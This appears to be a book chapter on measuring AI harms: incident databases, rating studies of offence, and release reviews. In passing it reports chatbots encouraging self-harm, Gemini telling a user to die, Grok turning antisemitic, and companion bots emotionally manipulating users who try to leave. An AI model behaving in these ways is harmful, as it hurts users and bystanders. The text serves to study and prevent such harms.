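One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, but it cannot show how common the mechanism is. The Grok case showed that an instruction about tone can turn a chatbot antisemitic. We cannot tell from Alciné's screenshot how many other people Google Photos had mislabelled, or how many million pictures it had labelled correctly. Incident counts help only if we also know the total number of outputs.

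The cases that reach the press are also unrepresentative. They mostly involve large companies and outputs that fit in a screenshot and immediately shock strangers. The press would probably never report on the patient who learned from a summary that his cancer had spread, because his distress makes sense only to someone who knows his situation, and he might not want to publish the letter. Screenshots can also be faked. When people first ridiculed AI Overviews in 2024, Google complained that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. The August 2026 reports are stronger because several people ran the searches themselves.

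A greater danger is misjudging what anyone could have foreseen. People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some participants read the account without an ending and gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Others, who read that the British had won but were asked to judge the chances as if they did not know, gave it more than one in two.

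Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found in 1995 that hindsight bias also affects blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and more than three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants were given the same information and also told that the flood had happened, and most of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precautions. Warning participants about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

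This objection applies to every "earlier sign" in the cases above. Reporters found the forum post about Sydney because they were looking for one, three months after its author wrote it. A large company's support forum holds many complaints, most of which come to nothing, and a reviewer in November 2022 would not have known which one mattered. Flickr's mistakes seem to predict the gorilla album only to someone who already knows about it. Other launches had equally worrying precedents and went well, but nobody writes case reports about them. Meyer, who had the most reason to blame Facebook's team, wrote a second post apologising to them for the uproar he had caused, and argued that failing to consider the worst case is a common fault across the industry.

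It would be fairer to judge each case only by what somebody had written down before release, how specific it was, and whether the people in charge had it. xAI's promises of May 2025 meet that standard well, because the company itself had named the hazard and the remedy. The Guardian's request to Microsoft was in writing but did not mention polls or deaths. The complaint about Sydney was very specific, but may never have reached anyone who could act on it. The public record from before the message to Reddy contains nothing more specific than the general knowledge that chatbots sometimes become hostile to their users.

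## What collections of incidents show about who is harmed

Single cases cannot show which harms are common, so researchers who want to know whom AI systems harm most use public databases of hundreds or thousands of incidents. An incident is a publicly recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Most of this research relies on the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

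### How incidents get into the databases

The AIID took its idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped to make flying safer. Anyone can submit a news article or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. An incident is any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, stress the word "alleged", because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on every claim. A submitter needs only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, according to Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) in *From Incidents to Insights*.

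People also curate the AIAAIC repository, where "incident" means a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles about AI. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents (where harm happened), hazards (where it plausibly could have) and unrelated news. The monitor counts only injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human or legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Offence is not on the list, and distress fits most easily as harm to health.

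These methods produce very different totals. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap comes from double counting, because the monitor groups articles about an event for only four days and later articles are likely to appear as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four individual cases remained. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures, partly addresses this problem by checking each OECD entry for actual harm before counting it.

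### Mostly bystanders

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automatic and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers categorised each incident, recording up to two harmed parties, up to two harms and all the failures that seemed to have contributed. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, then worked separately and settled disagreements by discussion. Where a report did not establish whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they categorised the case as if that had been the wrong decision.

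Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Malicious use was by far the most common failure, with 198 incidents, or four in ten. Another 80 involved AI that people used without disclosing it or where others did not want it. For example, somebody won an art competition with a generated picture. There were 36 breaches of contextual norms, where a system did not behave as its users expected, and 13 failures of safety guardrails.

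Relatively few of the 499 incidents involved a system upsetting somebody by what it said. Li and colleagues counted 69 psychological harms, of which 46 were sexualisation, 12 were harassment, abuse or intimidation, and only 5 were emotional distress. Incidents that combined psychological harm with malicious use were usually pornographic fakes of real people. Under other categories, they counted 48 cases of toxic content, 22 of defamation and 12 of stereotyping.

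Users and bystanders were harmed by different failures, which matters for testing. Users were most commonly harmed by hallucination, where a system presents false statements as fact, and a developer can look for that by testing the model alone. Bystanders were mostly harmed by what users chose to do. Li and colleagues conclude that protecting bystanders requires evaluations of how people use a system, and that even these are unlikely to be enough. One reason is that some products are made for abuse. Every tool that Li and colleagues could identify behind a fake nude was built on an open-source model, which anyone can download and alter. The maker of such a tool doesn't want to block the request, so the organisation that released the original model may be the last one with a reason to add a safeguard.

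The small number of guardrail failures is weak evidence of how well guardrails work. The coders had only public reports, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a filter failed, a user got round it or the system never had one. The same problem affects the code most relevant to foresight, "unanticipated use", which applies when a developer fails to anticipate a plausible use of its system. Li and colleagues applied it to six incidents. This doesn't mean that developers foresaw the other 493, because news reports seldom reveal what a developer expected.

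An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about who is harmed. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system and that most of the harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems, citing a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues that also found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

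That explanation is plausible, since generative AI lets one person make something and aim it at another. But some of the contrast may come from how researchers define a user. Richards and colleagues sorted 962 AIID incidents, again involving AI of all kinds, by who was harmed, and allowed several groups per incident. They found harm to users in 35 percent of incidents, to members of the public going about ordinary life in 39 percent, and to vulnerable people in 34 percent. The figure for users is far from a vast majority, although the collection includes many recent deepfakes. Richards and colleagues also have a separate group, "participants", for people such as job applicants who must deal with screening software because they want the job. Another researcher could reasonably count those applicants as users because they interacted with the system.

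### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or faced a credible risk of harm. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, the source that Li and colleagues had rejected. Jiao and colleagues gave each incident one code for harm to the child or a small group, one for harm to the wider population and one for the failure most directly involved.

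The largest category of harm to children was "representation, dignity and social identity", with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm, with 409. Despite its broad name, the first category consists mostly of sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131), with only 28 incidents of other kinds. Jiao and colleagues' examples for this category include a chatbot persona that imitated a teenager who had recently died. The psychological category is more mixed and includes 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use, 69 of self-harm, 66 of deteriorating health, 62 of exposure to toxic content and 36 of emotional distress.

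Violations of contextual norms were the most common failure, with 398 incidents, compared with 228 for malicious use and 196 for technical failures of all kinds. These violations occur when somebody puts a system into a setting where it breaks expectations about safety, age, supervision or consent. For example, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this as a contextual failure because the main problem was the audience, not a defect in the model.

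These 398 are not directly comparable with the 36 that Li and colleagues found, because the two codes have the same name but largely different meanings. Li and colleagues used theirs for outputs that disappointed users, such as gibberish, and classed it as a fault of development, whereas Jiao and colleagues class theirs as a fault of deployment, meaning how an organisation puts a system to use.

Two of the coders independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents before comparing notes, and they did not always agree. Jiao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failures. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.58 for whether a case rested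 on a worst-case assumption. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

This affects the exact figures more than the comparison of 398 contextual-norm violations with 196 technical failures. The coders had particular trouble telling contextual-norm violations from breaches of regulations. Both belong to a wider group of 779 deployment failures, so confusing them would change the 398 but leave the group about four times as large as the technical one. Coding only one failure per incident also affects the balance. At a high school in the Baltimore area, detection software mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a technical failure, although they describe the error as ordinary and blame its severity on the procedure, in which no person checked the alarm before the police responded.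 Another coder could have called it a deployment failure, which would widen the gap.

Jiao and colleagues did not record whether each harmed child had used the AI system, so their study cannot show whether more of the children were bystanders or users. Some were clearly bystanders, such as the girls in Almendralejo, Spain, whose classmates used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. No control on the girls' own online activity could have prevented this.

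### What the press notices

All these counts depend heavily on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. A shocking reply from an American chatbot passes these filters easily if it goes viral, but slow or scattered harm to people the English-language press rarely covers usually does not.

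This bias may inflate the share of bystanders among recorded victims. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational and familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonation, and deepfakes account for many of their incidents with bystander victims. A chatbot upsetting a user at home is less newsworthy. Bystanders may still be the majority of those whom generative AI seriously harms, but the databases are not enough to establish this.

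The interests of contributors also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AIID had received, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Richards and colleagues noticed a cluster of incidents about police technology, including software that locates gunfire, and suspected that it partly reflected what a small team of editors had chosen to submit. Companies could correct some of this imbalance by reporting their own failures, but *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that both developers and users reported too little.

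### Dividing harm by exposure

Rising totals are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AIID's incident reports grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the previous year's total by October. Meanwhile, the OECD observed that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. A count combines at least three quantities:

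recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that reach the record

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with a chatbot. If it triples while the other two factors stay the same, recorded incidents triple, although each conversation is as safe as before. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating harm and exposure separately for each of two periods, then dividing harm by exposure, as epidemiologists do with diseases. They tried this on conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a response as bad if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

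| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor | 1 | 3 |

Bad responses rose by two-thirds, or 1.6 million, but the chance of getting one fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the rise would think chatbots had become more dangerous, though looking at the rate alone could miss the additional bad responses. The last row isn't directly comparable with those above it because it counts suicides and other cases of serious harm, but it suggests that little of what happens in private conversations ever becomes an incident.

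The estimates are rough. They are based on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on the assumption that users of other chatbots behave similarly and get similar responses. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 59 percent to their conclusion that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and 32 percent to the possibility that the data support no classification at all.

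Comparing two periods shows the trend correctly if the press misses the same share of cases in both, even if that share is 99 in 100. But press interest changes, and in these years lawsuits over teenagers' suicides drew attention to this kind of case.

It is hard to find a suitable denominator for calculating how often bystanders are harmed. The number of people who use an image generator is a poor guide to a particular schoolgirl's risk of appearing in a fake nude. That risk depends on how many people try to make one, which they don't disclose. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with deepfake scams and could not classify the trend.

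### Whether quiet humiliation gets in

Jiao and colleagues list the codes they prepared but did not use for any of the 1,331 incidents, including "anxiety / distress", "dehumanization / objectification", "stigmatization" and "marginalization".

These categories could stay at zero even if children were distressed or degraded. The coders used a separate code for emotional distress 36 times, so the zero for "anxiety / distress" is probably due to the two labels overlapping. A fake nude objectifies the girl it shows, but the coders filed such pictures under sexualisation. They could record only one harm to the child per incident, so a more serious or more specific harm displaced the rest. For example, they recorded the case of the student whom police handcuffed over a bag of chips as a loss of rights and freedoms. Most people would also call it humiliating, but the dataset does not record that.

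Those humiliations were recorded in the databases, though under another label. Less public ones are probably seldom recorded. The speaker who stammers, for example, may never see the meeting notes that belittled her. If she does, she may blame whoever sent them and not realise that software wrote the description. A complaint to her manager would stay inside the company. She also has a good reason not to approach a journalist, because an article would show the description to many more people. If she approached one anyway, the AIID could accept the case, but the OECD's monitor would accept it only if it involved a breach of her rights or harm to her health.

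Because an incident has to pass every filter, modest differences at each one compound. If a viral insult had a nine-in-ten chance of passing each of the six filters, it would enter a database about half the time. If a private humiliation had a three-in-ten chance at each, about 7 in every 10,000 would get in. The AI Incident Database keeps a separate list of "issues", which includes alleged harms that nobody has yet detected, but somebody has to suspect such a harm to submit it.

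Children are even less likely to be heard. Jiao and colleagues note that every incident in their collection came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account. Some harms are too private or diffuse for anyone to report. For these, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of how common they are and data from the companies that run the systems.

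## Rating studies and why people disagree about offence

Harms that nobody reports are not recorded as incidents, but researchers can still look for them by showing outputs to people, called raters, and asking what they think. Companies use the same method before release to decide which outputs count as offensive. The raters' answers also train automated graders, which apply the raters' judgements to far more outputs.

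### How an output gets its label

A rating study needs instructions, several raters for each output, a rule for combining their answers into a label, and a measure of how far the raters agree. Changing the instructions, the raters or the rule can change the label.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports judgements on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the smaller of its two collections, raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions on subjects such as serious harm, hatred of a group, misinformation and the promotion of brands. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe", whether the rater had objected to racism or to a product endorsement.

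Even a simple question leaves a lot to the rater's judgement. *SimBench* (2025) reprints an item from the larger collection in which the chatbot, after friendly small talk, says "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The rater has to decide whether this is unsafe for any reason. One reader may find the reply considerate and another may find it sulky, but neither reaction determines whether it is unsafe.

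Giving raters a definition can help. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) told half their raters that extremely offensive language meant profanity or very rude words used to insult a person or group. Google's advice about being alone with an African would not count as extremely offensive under that definition, because it was polite and not meant to insult anyone. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) gave no definition, because they wanted to know what raters found offensive. They accept that detailed definitions could reduce disagreement. But a definition may do this by excluding kinds of offence that its writer never thought of.

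Most such studies use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. The researchers then take a majority vote, or average the scores and compare the result with a threshold. To measure agreement, they often use Krippendorff's alpha, as Jiao and colleagues did for their coders, or something similar:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

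Studies of offence often report agreement between raters, corrected for chance, of 0.25 or lower. Agreement is 0.25 if two raters who see the same output disagree 30 percent of the time, and would disagree 40 percent of the time if the answers were shuffled among the outputs (1 − 30/40 = 0.25).

### Beliefs, groups and countries

Researchers long treated such disagreement as error and averaged the ratings. Sap and colleagues studied who disagrees and why. They asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts, all written by people, and to answer questions about their own beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that insulted nobody.

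Beliefs predicted the ratings better than race did. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.57 (0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect inverse one). Black raters rated those posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters 3.59. A further study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings, though with weaker statistical support. So a company that recruits raters of every race may still end up with a pool that mostly shares one outlook.

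Aroyo and colleagues compared ordinary raters with experts. In their smaller collection, 104 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, and a specialist in safety rules also labelled each one. The raters' majority verdict differed from the specialist's on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent of all 350, the specialist had said "unsafe" and the majority "safe". The ratings alone can't show whether the crowd missed real harms or the specialists applied company rules that most people don't share.

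Davani and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 countries, where 4,309 people rated 4,554 social media comments in English. Comments that mentioned gender, sexuality or religion divided the regions most. One comment, which complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism, was offensive by the combined ratings from the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not by those from Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere or the Chinese one. Some comments had only three raters per region, so one person could decide a region's result. Agreement within regions was between 0.09 and 0.14, barely higher than the 0.09 to 0.11 between regions, so where people live is a weak guide to what will offend them.

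More recent work has moved from human-written text to AI images and the requests people make of AI. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, each defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. Agreement between raters was 0.24. The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen white rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The equivalent probability for a woman compared with a man is 0.55.

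Small average differences between groups can still change whether an image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary reviews with five raters per image. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, Black, Latino and South Asian panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that a panel of everyone else would probably have passed.

They also asked each rater how harmful other people would find the image. Raters generally expected others to mind more than they did themselves, and the gaps between groups narrowed, to 0.53 for Black and white raters and 0.52 for women and men. People can evidently anticipate offence they do not feel, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to foresee it. However, it is much easier to sense that somebody will mind than to guess correctly who will mind which image.

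In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The raters' traits, such as their education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2 percent of the variation in scores, or 7 percent when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27 percent, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Part of the gap between traits and content comes from the study's design, because the requests ranged from harmless to terrible and every rater saw the same ones.

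Raters in this study scored requests involving crime, self-harm or danger to children higher than requests involving psychological or social harm. This may be partly due to the instructions, which gave a question about the weather as the example for 0 and a question about trafficking children as the example for 100. Almost any insult looks trivial next to child trafficking, so a company that puts every kind of harm on one scale may underrate humiliation.

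None of these agreement figures applies to ordinary chatbot replies, such as recipes or train timetables, about which people presumably agree much more. Davani, Rastogi and Li, each with colleagues, deliberately favoured material likely to divide people, and Aroyo and colleagues used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot.

### Whether raters hold stable views

Disagreement between people is easier to interpret if each person has a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether raters do by looking in the PluriHarms data for people who had scored two versions of the same request. One rater gave the maximum score, 100, to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave the minimum, 0, to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing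 automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that individual raters gave to three pairs of requests the team considered equivalent. In 71 percent of the 281 comparisons, the rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other. In about 17 percent, they differed by more than 30 points.

The two reactor requests may not be equivalent. A person who knows nothing about reactors could reasonably read "maximize reactor power output" as an engineering question and the mention of ignored alarms as sabotage. A single swing in the ratings could also be a misclick. But if the rater's opinion depended on such phrases, it was not a settled view about helping people endanger a reactor, and a company that used only one version would not have noticed.

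Some answers may reflect no opinion at all. In another dataset, the same person scored an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues connect this with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They distinguish such answers from opinions that people form on the spot. Those opinions still carry some information because they reflect considerations that matter to the person, but different wording may bring different considerations to mind.

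When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority's judgement changed for 18.6 percent of the 150 requests, or about 28. The less consistent half of the raters had scored requests about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A rater who gives almost everything a high score will also look consistent, so this gap does not show that careful people see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the systems trained on the ratings. They also found that a rater's background and beliefs barely predicted inconsistency, so a company cannot easily screen for it when recruiting.

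These results concern judgements of harm, often on technical subjects. People probably have firmer opinions about jokes on their own religion than laypeople have about boron. Companies could check this cheaply by showing raters some outputs twice, in different words and on different days.

### How a majority vote can hide the targets

Suppose that 100 raters judge an output that mocks a religious minority, and that 15 of them belong to it.

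| | Raters | Call it offensive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the mocked group | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 85 | 17 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 29% |

The output passes easily under a majority vote, although 12 of the 15 raters it mocks find it offensive. Careless answers probably don't explain this pattern. If the 29 objections had been spread at random among all the raters, the chance of 12 or more coming from those 15 people would be about one in 80,000.

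Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not help. With these rates of objection, a majority would call the output offensive only if the mocked group made up more than half the pool. A minority spread thinly through the population can therefore be outvoted every time, however strongly its members feel.

A company that uses a normal number of raters may not see the problem. If it picks five of the 100 at random, there is a 44 percent chance that none of them belongs to the group, and about a one in seven chance that at least three of the five object.

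### Other ways to count the answers

The company could report the results by group, so that whoever decides on the release sees 80 percent and 20 percent instead of a combined 29 percent. But the groups are small, which makes their percentages uncertain. If 12 of 15 people object, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 93 percent, which still suggests that most of the group would object. If four of five people object, it runs from about 38 to 96 percent, which is too wide to tell whether most of the group would.

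Reliable figures for many groups require many raters. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 people but got only about one answer per group for each image. That was enough to compare the groups across hundreds of images, but not to determine what young South Asian women, for example, thought of a particular image. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a company tests 30 groups and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly signalling a problem, a harmless output will produce 1.5 false alarms on average.

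Another option is to give more weight to the people whom an output targets. If their answers receive a share *w* of the total weight, the score in the example is:

score = *w* × 80% + (1 − *w*) × 20%

Weighting the two groups equally gives exactly 50 percent, which is not a majority. To flag the output, the company has to give the 15 members more than half the total weight, so that each of their votes counts nearly six times as much as an outsider's. Margalit's presumption in favour of vulnerable minorities' interpretations of gestures would support this weighting. But somebody has to decide who the targets are. That is simple for a joke about one religion and much harder for Gemini's pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, which offended several groups for different reasons.

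Members of a group also disagree with one another. Three of the 15 in the example saw no offence, and giving the group extra weight does not make its majority represent them. In some broad categories, members agree with one another barely more than they agree with outsiders. Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. Women scored 1.04, and Black raters aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39. Narrower groups can show shared views more clearly, but they make the shortage of raters worse.

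A more political objection is that such rules give a veto to the most easily offended. This is a serious problem if one complaint can block an output. If each of 100 raters has a 1 percent chance of objecting to something harmless, at least one will object to 63 percent of harmless outputs. Requiring a majority of the targeted group to object largely avoids this, since that would take eight of the 15.

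The objection is stronger if any group can block outputs. In Sap and colleagues' larger set of posts, conservative raters tended to find posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. If conservatives could block outputs on that basis, a chatbot might no longer be able to write the way many Black Americans speak. Giving extra weight only to people whom the output mocks or describes would prevent this particular result. Davani and colleagues are more cautious. They do not treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's, and they warn that a group's greater tendency to find content offensive does not necessarily justify a different policy for that group.

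Sap and colleagues suggest that researchers model the whole distribution of answers, including who gave which answer, instead of reducing it to one label. A model could then predict that 29 percent of people would object to the joke and that one group would object disproportionately. It could also predict individual reactions. When Li, Mire and colleagues gave a language model 100 scores from one person, it predicted that person's remaining scores with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. With the crowd's average scores instead, the error was about 26 points.

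Such predictions could help a chatbot avoid upsetting its user, but they are less useful for protecting bystanders. A man who enjoys jokes about a minority would get more of them, and a model of his tastes doesn't protect the people he sends them to. Even with a predicted distribution of ratings, somebody still has to decide how much offence, and to whom, is enough to hold back an output. If some of the raters' answers were arbitrary, the model will learn those too.

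### Experiments on what people feel

In most of these studies, raters judge words or pictures that concern somebody else. Vidhay Reddy was frightened for more than a day after Gemini told him to die, but a rater who saw the same message in a long list would probably mark it as unsafe and move on.

Very few experiments measure how people feel after receiving an insulting or degrading AI output. One likely reason is ethical, since measuring how much a racist insult hurts would require researchers to insult participants. Even in their rating study, Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to see it. The closest experiments involve other kinds of unpleasant output.

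In *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (2014), participants chatted freely with bots that had different emotional styles. The bot's style affected participants' reported feelings even though they knew they were talking to software. It affected those feelings more than it affected how realistic or coherent they found the conversation.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a design that researchers could adapt for insults. Participants talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some got a polite farewell, while others got a manipulative reply based on messages from real apps, such as a plea not to leave because the chatbot existed only for them. Participants then rated how they had felt immediately after reading the reply. This is much closer to a user's experience than an ordinary rating study, because the message was addressed to the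 participant and followed a real conversation.

It is still unclear whether an insult from software hurts as much as one from a person. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (2025) reports that people's emotional reactions to an error depend on whether a human or an AI made it. How much agency they saw in the human or AI had no significant effect. People might likewise take a chatbot's insult less to heart than a colleague's, but the comparison is weak because a mistake doesn't express contempt.

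In the experiment that came closest to measuring humiliation, researchers randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Among Black participants, those who got the error-prone assistant were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem and a less positive mood. White participants did not show this pattern. The sample was small, but the result fits earlier interviews and surveys that *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises, in which African American users described frustration and resignation at speech recognition errors and felt that the technology was not designed for them. A rater who read transcripts of conversations with the error-prone assistant would probably have seen some misheard words and nothing offensive.

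## How a review before release works, step by step

Before an organisation can show outputs to raters, somebody has to think of which ones to show. Much of this work happens in the release review. For example, a phone company might plan a feature that picks an old photograph each morning and displays it on the owner's home screen with a cheerful caption. An AI model writes the caption from the picture, its date and its location, and has no other information about the people shown.

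Four photographs will cause trouble:

- A five-year-old girl plays on a beach. She died the following winter, and the phone belongs to her mother. The caption is "Can't wait for the next beach day!"
- A woman stands beside a former partner, whom she left because he hit her. The caption is "Still the cutest couple!"
- A man with facial palsy, which stops one side of his face from moving, is a guest at his cousin's wedding. The cousin's phone displays "Somebody's pulling a funny face!"
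- A man has shaved his head after his father's death, as sons in many Hindu families do. The caption is "Bold new haircut!"

Each caption is a fair guess from the picture alone, and none contains a rude word.

### Four voluntary guides

The company can borrow its procedure from published documents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form for product teams, and the accompanying *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains it with prompts and a worked example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, lists suggested actions for generative AI in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), a standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. Derczynski and colleagues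 proposed RiskCards, short records that each describe one way a language model can cause harm.

All of these are voluntary for the phone company. Microsoft requires its own teams to write impact assessments, but nobody else has to use its form. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the broader framework behind the profile as voluntary and under revision. ISO/IEC offer their standard as guidance for organisations of any size.

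### Uses and misuse

For each intended use, Microsoft asks a team to describe who will use the system, for what purpose and where. The phone team writes that owners will enjoy old memories at home. Following Microsoft's guide, the team then lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sorts them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. One member points out that people also look at their phones at work, where a colleague may see the screen. Another imagines a teenager loading pictures of a classmate and posting the cruellest captions.

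This exercise is good at identifying who else might see an output, which greatly affects how humiliating it is. The caption about the funny face does limited damage if the cousin reads it alone, but it makes the man with palsy a public joke if the cousin's phone is connected to the television at a family party.

But none of the four photographs involves misuse. In every case the owner uses the product as the company intended, so a team that imagines only bullies and hackers will miss all four problems. To find failures in ordinary use, the guide usefully suggests imagining a very negative news story about the system. NIST also suggests taking account of known past incidents, and Facebook's "Year in Review" was almost the same product. Anyone who remembers Eric Meyer's experience with it will probably list the photograph of the dead child within minutes. They are less likely to think of the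 shaved head, because no equally famous case would suggest it.

### Listing the people affected

Microsoft's guide has prompts for ten kinds of people, including end users, communities, malicious actors and "associated parties" such as family members. It advises teams to name at least one person for each. The guide uses "bystanders" to mean people near the system, such as passers-by. The people in the photographs fit better under another prompt, which covers people whom a system evaluates or makes predictions about, whether or not they chose it.

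The guide's worked example could mislead the phone team. It concerns software that predicts how long hospital patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The imaginary team considers listing past patients but leaves them out, because their data is anonymous and the working system cannot affect them. That is reasonable for hospital beds, but a phone team that copied the reasoning would cross out everyone who is no longer part of the owner's life, including the girl and the former partner.

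Derczynski and colleagues warn more explicitly that people who appear in an output have no say in the process and may not know the text exists. Each card pairs a kind of person with a kind of harm. The sample card for hate speech lists psychological harm to the reader, social harm to the group described and legal harm to whoever publishes the text. A card for the haircut caption might list psychological harm to the mourner and social harm to Hindus, whose rite the caption treats as a fashion choice.

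### Writing down what could hurt them

Microsoft's guide next offers questions about possible harms. One is how the system might stereotype, erase or demean somebody because of their demographic group. This question could help the team identify the mourning rite, and also the facial palsy if the team counts disabled people as a demographic group. It won't help them identify the dead child or the former partner, because the harm in those cases doesn't depend on a demographic group. A separate question about physical or psychological injury could help them identify both.

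The form has a suitable question for every photograph, but somebody still has to supply the example. A team that has never encountered these situations may answer with a rule that sounds sensible but doesn't cover the photograph.

| Photograph | Question that could reveal the problem | Rule an inexperienced team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Dead child | Could it cause psychological injury? | Skip funerals and hospitals |
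| Former partner | Could it cause psychological injury? | Let people delete photographs |
| Facial palsy | Could it demean a group? | Ban insulting words for disabilities |
| Mourning rite | Could it demean a group? | Write no jokes about places of worship |

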